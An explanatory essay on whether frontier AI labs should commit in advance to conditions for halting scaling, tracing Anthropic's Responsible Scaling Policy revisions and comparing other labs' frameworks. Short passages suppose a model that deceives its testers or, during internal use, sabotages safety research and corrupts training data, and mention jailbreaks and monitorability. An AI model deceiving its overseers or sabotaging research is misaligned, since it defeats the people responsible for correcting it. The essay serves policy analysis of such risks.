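# Should frontier AI labs commit in advance to the conditions under which they would halt scaling?

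## What it means to commit to a halt

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models. The abilities that make these models useful also make them dangerous, because a model that can explain a laboratory protocol to a student can also explain it to a terrorist. Since 2023 some of these companies have published policies promising to stop work on stronger models if tests reveal a specified danger before a specified protection is ready. Others have made no such promise, and in February 2026 Anthropic, one of the first to make it, dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. People who agree about the dangers still disagree about whether a company should make such a commitment.

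### The vocabulary

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. There is no official cutoff. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects competing definitions based on capability relative to the best existing models, danger, and the computing power used in training. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold for computing power and lets the boundary move with the technology. The definition relative to other models matters most for halts, because a lab that stops while others continue will gradually fall behind the frontier.

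A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its network affect one another. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the lab feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Much of the second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human judgements or from an automatic check that mathematics or code is correct.

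Scaling means making models more capable, though not necessarily bigger, by training with more computing power, more data or better methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, the stage after pretraining, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A lab that promised only to stop pretraining could therefore keep scaling.

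Once a model works, the lab's own staff and systems can use it, for instance to write code or produce training data for the next model. This internal use often starts well before public release. In a public release, the lab gives outsiders access to the model, either through a product it controls or by publishing the weights, which it can never recall.

A halt means stopping a stated activity, whether training, internal use or release. A pause is a halt that the lab intends to end.

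### Where the idea came from

The idea took its present form in September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on 26 September, defines a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities, was then called ARC Evals; it became an independent nonprofit and took its new name that December. It had already been advising several parties on such policies, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates that company's first version to 19 September, a week before METR's post.

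Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with ARC Evals on the idea, gave it a more general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In an if-then commitment, a developer says that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development until they are, if necessary. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in 2024, had also used the phrase, calling on companies to state which safety measures they would take if they found particular dangerous capabilities. That is close to the first part of Karnofsky's commitment. The second part adds a promise to halt if the safeguards are not ready, and most of the later dispute has been about that promise.

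### The five parts of a stop condition

A stop condition is a rule of this kind with the details filled in. A lab writes it beforehand, and a complete one has five parts:

- the trigger, which is the finding that sets the rule off
- the scope of the halt, meaning which activities stop and for which models
- the release condition, which is what the lab must show before the halted work may resume (the word refers to releasing the work, not to releasing the model to the public)
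- the decider, who judges whether the trigger or the release condition has been met
- the revision rule, which governs how the lab may change the other four

ARC Evals divided the commitment slightly differently, into limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Accountability covered both who carries out the policy and how the policy changes. These are better treated separately, because a lab can have a scrupulous decision-maker and still rewrite the policy.

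Suppose a hypothetical lab, Northfield, is training a model that has begun to give people with no background in biology real help with a dangerous pathogen, and its security would not stop a competent thief from copying the weights. Each problem makes the other worse. Northfield can train the model to refuse dangerous questions, but as Karnofsky explains in the Carnegie Endowment primer, someone who has the weights can undo that training. Safeguards on Northfield's product would not protect anyone from a stolen copy.

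#### Trigger

A halt condition should be specific enough that two honest people reading the same test results would agree on whether the model meets it. "The model is dangerous in biology" is too vague. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and asks whether the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Nobody can test this directly, because that would involve making the weapon, so Northfield needs a substitute, such as a supervised trial in which novices attempt the hardest steps with a harmless organism, half of them using the model and half using only a search engine.

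Northfield's trigger might then be that the group with the model completes those steps at least twice as often as the other group, and that outside testers have not yet tried and failed to steal the weights. The second condition is essential because it limits the halt to cases where a dangerous capability lacks the matching protection. Northfield would also be wise to set the first threshold somewhat below the level it fears, because more training or better tools may improve the model after the trial.

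#### Scope

The two founding texts differ on what a developer should do with a model whose weights it cannot protect. In ARC Evals' worked example, the developer should secure the weights as well as it can and avoid developing further models with the same capability. In Karnofsky's stricter example, it should not deploy *or even store* the model until it can store it safely. That could require Northfield to delete a system that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose Northfield instead chooses something in between. It stops training this model and any stronger one, releases nothing, and moves the weights to isolated machines that only a few security staff can reach, but it continues work on weaker models.

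#### Release condition

Northfield could promise to resume scaling once it has installed a new security system, or once a skilled outside team has spent two months trying to steal the weights and failed. Only the second condition tests whether a thief would succeed. It also has to specify the kind of attacker, because security that stops a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service, and the lab could otherwise choose the easier attacker later. If Northfield also wants to sell the model, it needs a further test, in which people paid to extract pathogen advice from the finished product fail to get it.

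#### Decider

The chief executive knows the most but also has the most to lose from a halt. A board may be slower and less informed. An outside body has less reason to favour the lab but relies on it for access. Northfield might let its safety officer declare the trigger met, and require a board committee to approve resumption after reading the outside testers' report. The rule should also specify whether the halt continues when these people disagree, because that determines whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to resume or on those who don't.

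#### Revision rule

Some power to revise the commitment is hard to avoid while the tests are new, but it can undermine everything else in the commitment. After Anthropic changed its policy in 2026, Karnofsky defended the change in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and commenters on the LessWrong copy argued over whether the earlier text had ever been a commitment. One side held that the text had clearly stated when the company would pause, and that changing it later was a separate matter. A critic replied that the real condition was whether the leadership thought pausing was a good idea, since it could rewrite the policy if it did not. Northfield could partly address this objection by requiring ninety days' public notice of any change and barring changes to the rule during a halt it has triggered. These measures would not fully answer the objection, because a company can also repeal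 its own notice period.

Both founding texts also allowed for an escape clause, which lets a lab relax its rule, usually because a competitor is not following a similar one. Such a clause belongs in the written rule from the start, so that outsiders can see how much it permits.

### What falls outside the definition

Several other undertakings resemble a stop condition and often go by the same names in public argument. Northfield could announce any of these instead:

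| Undertaking | What it would mean for Northfield | Difference from a stop condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional pause | Train nothing stronger for six months, starting today | No trigger: work stops whatever the tests find |
| Delay of release only | Finish training, but keep the model from customers until safeguards work | Training and internal use continue |
| Safety goal | Aim to make the weights theft-proof by next year | Nothing stops if the lab misses the date |
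| General promise | Scale only as fast as is responsible | No stated finding would oblige anyone to act |
| Legal ban | Obey a statute that forbids such models | The state decides, revises and punishes |

Readers most easily miss the distinction between delaying release and halting development. Delaying release would leave Northfield's weights as easy to steal as before. Published policies treat the two separately. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve companies' policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA had them only for halting development.

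The line between a voluntary commitment and a law is less sharp than the table suggests. A legislature could enact an if-then rule, and Karnofsky hoped that voluntary versions would serve as prototypes for regulation. Such a law would have the same five parts, but the lab would not control the last two. Bengio and colleagues kept laws and commitments distinct. They wanted governments to be ready to halt development in response to worrying capabilities, and companies to make if-then commitments that would apply until regulation was complete.

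### Two hard cases

Suppose Northfield's release condition is a list of forty security measures. Each time a new model approaches the trigger, managers pull engineers off other projects and the team finishes the list with a week to spare. If no training run stops in years of doing this, the rule has changed only the order in which Northfield does things.

That may be worth having. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the rewrite of its policy, recalled that the first aim in 2023 was to create "forcing functions", pressures that would make companies hurry to build protections. A substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". He credits Anthropic's old policy with making its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He has a stake in the matter, but the claim is modest and he is frank about where the policy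 worked badly.

Northfield's rule is a stop condition, though one not yet needed, if training would stop were the list unfinished on the day. A list made up entirely of tasks that money and overtime can complete will never hold up training for long, so it works as a schedule. A list that includes a result, such as an expert team's failure to steal the weights, can hold up training for as long as the team keeps succeeding. Anthropic's policy worked in both ways, by Karnofsky's account in the same post. At one level of capability, the company could put the required protections in place through concentrated effort. The next level was generally understood to require defending the weights against state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to do that in the time available without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

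The other hard case is a lab that halts training but keeps using the model internally. This meets the definition of a halt, since a stated activity has stopped, but it may leave most of the danger in place. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the systems that support this work among labs' uses of their own models. A model with undesirable aims, or one that an intruder had tampered with, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data. Progress might not slow much either. The paper cites an Anthropic figure for staff using one unreleased model, whose productivity gain averaged fourfold. A lab that spent a three-month training halt on research with that kind of help might develop better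 methods and make up much of the lost time.

However, the model may be the lab's best tool for repairing the fault that caused the halt, so a ban on all internal use could prolong the halt. Whether to allow internal use depends largely on the trigger. Northfield fears theft, and every extra employee or machine with access to the weights gives thieves another way in, so limited use by a few security staff on isolated machines seems defensible. If the trigger were instead evidence that the model was deceiving its developers, internal use would be the dangerous activity, and halting only training would not stop it. A lab that promises to "pause" without saying whether that covers internal use will have to decide during the emergency.

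A lab without a rule can still halt if its leaders choose to after looking at test results, the state of their defences and what competitors are doing. A lab can also settle some parts of a rule early and leave others open, for example by naming what would trigger a halt but not what would allow work to resume. The question is whether a frontier lab should decide in advance what triggers a halt, what the halt covers, what allows work to resume, who decides and how the rule can be changed, or settle these when the time comes.

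## What the labs have promised

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times since September 2023. The early versions came close to a full stop condition. The current one requires the company to delay in only two situations, and neither is likely to arise while several labs have similar capabilities and some protect their models poorly. As written, the frameworks that OpenAI and Meta published in 2025 contain a clearer duty to stop than Anthropic's current policy.

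### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic modelled the original policy on the safety levels of biological laboratories. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing a degree of dangerous capability with the protections it required. If a model was going to reach the next level before the protections for that level were ready, Anthropic would pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures.

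"Implicitly" meant that the pause followed from the logic of the levels, and both sides later argued about the word. But Anthropic also used much firmer language. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Readers were right to take that as a promise to halt.

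This rule was fairly complete when measured against the five parts of a stop condition. It required a halt to both training and deployment if a model reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards, and it allowed work to resume once the safeguards were in place. Anthropic kept the decision and the power to revise the rule for itself.

Anthropic loosened the details of its policy well before 2026. In version 2.0, of October 2024, it stopped using tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It required full assessments after six months of accumulated improvements, up from three months, or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (which counts better methods as well as more chips). It also dropped a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and the thresholds, saying that the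 science of testing could not yet support a precise figure. In version 2.1, of March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In version 2.2, two months later, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop.

Anthropic gave a reason for each of these changes, and some of the reasons are good. For example, a test written in 2023 may be the wrong test for a model built in 2025. But each change left more of the rule to the judgement of the people applying it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, describe a similar shift in the escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version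 on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

By early 2026 Anthropic was also having trouble telling whether its models had crossed a threshold it called AI R&D-4. A model would cross it by being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the resulting risks. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published a version of the policy without that threshold.

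### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, which Karnofsky called the biggest change of the rewrite. Earlier versions had also specified protections for two levels beyond current capabilities. Anthropic removed these and now considered such lists "overly rigid". It also removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, along with the duty to make an affirmative case on reaching it. Anthropic took radiological and nuclear weapons off the list of risks, and Williams and Freund could find no explanation for that.

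Most of what Anthropic kept as a commitment regardless of what its competitors do was work it was already doing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. These include classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, and security measures. Anthropic also keeps a Responsible Scaling Officer to run the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures.

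The more demanding requirements became recommendations for the whole industry, which the policy lists in a table beside Anthropic's own plans. For example, Anthropic thinks any developer whose model reaches the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons should be able to make a strong case that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. That would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale devised by the research institute RAND, a level meant to stop theft by states. At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, work out the most likely routes to such a weapon, and send policymakers its advice on detecting them.

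Anthropic has published its view of what safety requires but declined to commit to it unilaterally. Its main reason was that if one lab halted alone, less careful developers might take the lead. It also argued that its old thresholds had given it an incentive not to admit crossing them.

Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. One is a Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal model that poses significant further risk. Each report assesses the overall danger and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument (that competitors' models would impose much of the danger anyway), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, selects some of the company's directors.

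The other addition was the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will grade itself against these goals but calls them "not hard commitments", though it says it will try not to lower one merely because it cannot reach it. Some of the goals are substantial. One was to build an internal method of finding ways around Anthropic's classifiers that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), but missing it would not have stopped any training run.

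Opinions differ on the value of these additions. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came round to it, chiefly because they thought the Roadmap and the Risk Reports would make Anthropic more open. They particularly valued the information about internal models and the reasoning behind decisions to proceed, which no other lab was publishing in a structured way. They were less worried than others about the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they preferred honesty about its constraints to a promise it would not keep. But they were concerned that Anthropic would still set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That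 description is nearly right for what would make the company halt but slightly overstated for the safety measures, since Anthropic does bind itself to keep its ASL-3 protections.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version in force, took effect on 8 July 2026. The only clauses that oblige Anthropic to delay are in an appendix on competitors, and they apply only to models the policy calls "highly capable". That label applies if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing much of the research.

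"Dramatically" means at least double the normal rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale would have to grow about 9 × 9 = 81 times. Progress must be at least twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Both of these baseline rates are for progress without much help from AI.

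In July Anthropic narrowed this further. The second test would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress far faster than it would otherwise have been. For example, if a chip shortage halved the pace of the field and automated research doubled it again, the test would not be met, because Anthropic would see no particular reason to expect further acceleration. That may be a sensible way to detect runaway self-improvement, but it also means that a lab could hand most of its research to its models without meeting the second test.

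Suppose a model does qualify. Anthropic then has to delay in either of these cases:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

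A third clause applies when a competitor has found a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but says it will not necessarily delay.

The situation that most people worry about falls between the two binding cases. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model that it cannot show to be safe, and a rival with poor security is three months behind. The first clause does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly alone, and the second does not apply because the rival cannot make a strong safety argument. Anthropic may go ahead, but it must explain itself in a Risk Report and, if it relies on marginal risk, get the board and the Trust to agree. The same rival would also end Anthropic's duty to continue a delay already under way, since that duty lasts under the first clause only as long as Anthropic believes it has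 a significant lead.

These clauses do not mention biological weapons. A model could cross both of the policy's chemical and biological thresholds without triggering a duty to delay, although Anthropic would have to keep its ASL-3 protections in place. Williams and Freund thought it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not maintain those protections.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how it affects training and release. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish any new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

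Anthropic can still halt scaling. In version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, it added that it is free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and in the current version it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the clauses do not cover. That may be enough for anyone who trusts the company's leaders, though a lab with no policy could do the same.

The other revisions since February have been smaller. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined novel weapons production by whether a model can stand in for scarce experts, of whom there may be only a few hundred. Version 3.4 cut the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*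 (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of the policy. Activation need not involve a halt, since most of the policy's duties concern protections, reports and reviews.

### The Seoul commitments and the other labs

The other labs wrote their frameworks partly because they had promised governments they would. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and eleven other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which it would consider severe risks intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The signatories also committed, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

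The Seoul text is broader than anything in Anthropic's current policy. It covers development as well as deployment, and it makes no exception for what competitors do. It is weakened by letting each company choose its own thresholds, assess its own models, and change the thresholds later. Version 3.0 of the RSP is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text unless the thresholds Anthropic recommends for the whole industry do not count as ones it has set for itself.

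OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had frameworks by 2025. The table shows their 2025 wording beside Anthropic's from July 2026. Any of the four may have amended its framework since then.

| Lab and framework | Trigger | What stops | What lets work resume | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | A "highly capable" model, and either a clear lead or competitors who all have strong safety arguments | "AI development and deployment as needed" | A strong safety argument or the loss of the lead; in the other case, matching competitors' protections | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
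| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "Further development" | Safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI had yet to write | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | A model near a critical capability level, with no sufficient mitigation available | Possibly "deployment or further development" | "Adequate mitigations" | Google's internal governance bodies |
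| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, with no way to mitigate the risk | Development | A mitigation that works, with no test named | A leadership team at Meta |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | xAI's finding that a running system would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe | The running system, but not training | "A more targeted response" | xAI |

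OpenAI's clause, the bluntest, requires the company to "halt further development" once a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. At the lower level, High, safeguards need only be ready before deployment. The clause is stricter than most in that development stops by default while the standard is missing. But OpenAI had not defined the standard when it wrote the rule, so it would be doing so during a halt, when it had most to gain from a lenient one. One of its models has since reached the Critical level. The framework also contains an escape clause for cases in which a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

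Google DeepMind has not promised to halt if the available mitigations are not good enough. In that case, its response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold", so the company could carry on without breaking a promise while it looked for a better safeguard. The useful part of the framework is its tests, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level.

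Meta, by contrast, says that it will stop development if a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. "Uniquely" presumably means that no other tool would do the job. Meta would then not have to stop if another lab's model had the same ability, however dangerous both models were. The word works much like an escape clause, but readers are less likely to notice it because it is part of the definition of the danger.

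xAI comes closest to a halt in a passage about emergencies. If keeping a system running would make a catastrophe materially more likely, the company "would temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". This is a promise to turn off a product after something has gone wrong. A lab could keep it faithfully and never interrupt a training run.

### Two promises to stop

In November 2026 the leaders of the two best-known labs each made a promise that sounded stronger than anything in the frameworks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. After the third he adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

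Taken literally, this is a condition for stopping that is met when someone no longer believes safe AI is possible. Amodei does not say whose belief counts, what evidence should change it, or whether the stop would apply to a training run, all training of stronger models, or the whole company. The belief is also unusually hard to give up. Suppose Anthropic found that its newest model was deceiving its testers and that no known method fixed this. Under the old RSP, missing safeguards for that one model would have been enough to require a pause. But Amodei could accept both findings and still believe that safe AI is possible, perhaps with another year of research.

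Amodei's remark is nonetheless stronger than his company's policy in one way, because it makes no exception for what competitors do. In the RSP, Anthropic argues that if a careful lab stops while others continue, the world may end up less safe. If Amodei lost his confidence, he would have to reject that argument to keep his word.

In the same essay, Amodei also makes a much smaller promise that is far easier to check. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future AI more capable. The trigger and scope are both fairly clear, which shows that Anthropic can write a checkable rule when it wants to. But the halt ends after 14 days, whatever Anthropic has learned about the model by then, and Amodei calls it an experiment. Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop altogether, quotes the promise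 in order to attack it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and finds it almost too small to discuss.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next frontier model, to meet a higher standard of safety and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so the company held back without a published trigger requiring it to. That counts in favour of its leaders' judgement, but outsiders can learn little from it about what would make them do it again.

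OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November under the names of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. At the end of the post, they write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future to get it. They call this a commitment and say every frontier lab should be willing to make it.

*Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) quotes a November 2025 post in which OpenAI wrote that nobody should *deploy* superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. Within a year, OpenAI had made a promise about building them, which greatly widens the commitment for a lab that uses its models internally long before release.

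The trigger is no clearer. OpenAI does not say when a model becomes superintelligent, or how anyone would recognise that people were losing control of it. People could also lose control gradually, by delegating one decision after another, without any single training run being the obvious cause. Altman went further in September. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that the systems will stay under human control. That would put the burden of proof on the lab before training starts, as a stop condition requires. But he offered it as a principle for developers in general and did not say who would judge the case.

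OpenAI's post does outline a proper rule. A lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before progressing past each of a series of capability thresholds. The company suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. To pass the first threshold, labs would mainly have to show monitorability, meaning that people or tools can tell what a model is doing and why. But OpenAI proposes this as a standard for labs to share, and does not commit to following it alone. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, in a statement he published with the post and which is reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The post does not specify the perplexity at which the first threshold would fall or the monitorability test a model would have to pass. Until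 OpenAI supplies these details, it can train a model of any strength and still say it has kept its promise.

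## The case for deciding in advance

If OpenAI or any other lab filled in those details, it would lose some of its freedom to do whatever looks best at the time. That freedom is usually worth having, because a lab knows more about a model after training it than it did a year earlier. Anyone who wants the lab to give it up needs to explain what the lab or the public would gain.

### Judgement under pressure

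One argument for committing in advance is that it improves judgement. This assumes that a lab's leaders weigh some risks more sensibly before a decision becomes urgent, and that they will later follow the rule they wrote then.

Suppose Northfield believes its next model has a 2 percent chance of causing a harm of 100 units. The expected harm of going ahead is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. If a halt would remove the risk and cost 1 unit in lost income, Northfield should halt. Then a rival announces that it will launch a similar model in three weeks. Northfield's leaders now put the cost of halting at 3 units, and they go ahead, even though they have learned nothing about their own model and the expected harm is still 2 units.

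Whether Northfield should have bound itself depends on whether the extra 2 units are a real cost. They may be, for example if customers are about to sign long contracts with the rival. They may also reflect only the ordinary dread of watching a competitor launch, which will fade in a month. Halting loses Northfield 1 unit overall if the cost really is 3, but gains it 1 unit if the cost is still 1. With these numbers, Northfield should bind itself only if it expects such a rise in its estimate to come from pressure more often than from a real increase in the cost.

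Rivals launch models all the time, so Northfield can at least consider a year ahead whether a launch would be a good reason to proceed. If so, that belongs in the rule as an escape clause. If not, its leaders should distrust the idea when it occurs to them later. But a good release condition allows for new evidence about the model. If further tests lowered the estimated risk to 0.5 percent, the expected harm would be only 0.5, and even a halt costing 1 would be a mistake.

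In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Kydland and Prescott showed that a government that always chooses the best policy for the current situation can do worse than one that follows a rule, even if it is well informed and its aims never change. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain and does not want to pay for levees. But once houses stand there, protecting them is the best policy. People foresee this and build, and the government then builds the levees. A law against building there would have prevented both. Kydland and Prescott say that the failure is "not due to myopia", since the government weighs the future correctly at every step. The policy fails because other people predict the government's choices and act on their predictions.

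Their model is therefore more closely paralleled by what Northfield's staff do beforehand than by Northfield's change of heart, which is only an analogy. If the staff expect the leaders to waive safety requirements when a launch is near, salespeople will promise customers a date and managers will put the best engineers on the product. By the launch date, the safeguards are missing, customers are waiting, and going ahead may really be the best choice left. If the staff had believed that the leaders would enforce a rule, they would have acted differently a year earlier.

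Labs have an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold. This is a serious difficulty, and Anthropic gave it as one reason for its rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he disliked working that way. Similarly, a rule that requires Northfield to halt whenever the risk exceeds 1 percent gives its leaders a strong reason to conclude that the risk is just below 1 percent.

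Pressure to reach a certain finding is still easier to deal with than pressure to make a certain decision, because a test leaves a record and someone with no stake in the launch can run it. But this helps only if the lab has such a person run the test. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic was already trying out external reviews of its risk assessments, but had committed to them only at a very high level of capability. Leaders can also resist pressure without a rule, as some did when they halted work in 2026.

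### Preparation

A release condition lets a lab know well in advance what it will need. Safeguards take time to build, and a lab with no deadline may keep putting them off. In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky describes how a lab can forecast when its models will reach a threshold, then work out how many people it must assign to security and misuse prevention by that date. Test designers also benefit because they know which danger they are trying to measure. Karnofsky suggests that a human expert could play a future model and advise novices by chat, to show where they most need help. Testers could then turn the transcripts into quick questions for real models.

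The best evidence for this argument comes from Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, researchers gave priority to classifiers that guard against jailbreaks largely because the policy called for such protection. Making the classifiers work involved much of the company. Engineers had to run them cheaply inside the product, someone had to decide which customers to exempt, and partners selling the models on other platforms had to use the same protections. Most of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky doubts that the work would have happened without something very like the policy.

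How much protection this provided is less certain. One commenter on his post guessed that someone could still break almost any model with about ten hours' effort, which would barely delay a person seriously trying to build a biological weapon. The commenter admitted having thought about the question for only about five hours.

The next safety level motivated staff much less. Its requirements looked so far out of reach that staff could either try long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope the threshold came late. Karnofsky concluded that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and he compared this to running a faster 5K by chasing a personal record instead of the world record. He also thinks the old policy worked mostly because everyone knew that the leadership had publicly adopted a goal. If he is right, a public goal might work nearly as well without a commitment to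 halt.

He admits that embarrassment is a weaker incentive than having to stop training. A requirement that nobody can meet may be useless as a schedule but still work as a stop condition, because the lab has learned that it is about to build something it cannot protect. The case for preparation is strong, but most of the evidence comes from a level where Anthropic could meet the requirement without stopping.

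### Agreement between people who disagree

Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can agree to the same rule, because the first expects it to bring in safeguards soon and the second expects it to require little more than some tests. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores the labs, recommends conditional commitments for this reason. Hubinger (2023), a research scientist at Anthropic who helped draft its first scaling policy, adds in *RSPs are pauses done right* that labs and governments are much more willing to give up value they might have in the future than value they already have.

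That willingness to sign should worry supporters a little. If a lab signs because a halt is far off, it will have a reason to back out when a halt is near, as Northfield did.

People who agree on a rule may still disagree about whether its condition has been met. Anthropic reported roughly this problem in February 2026. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that the company supported gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. The thresholds created less agreement about the danger than Anthropic had hoped.

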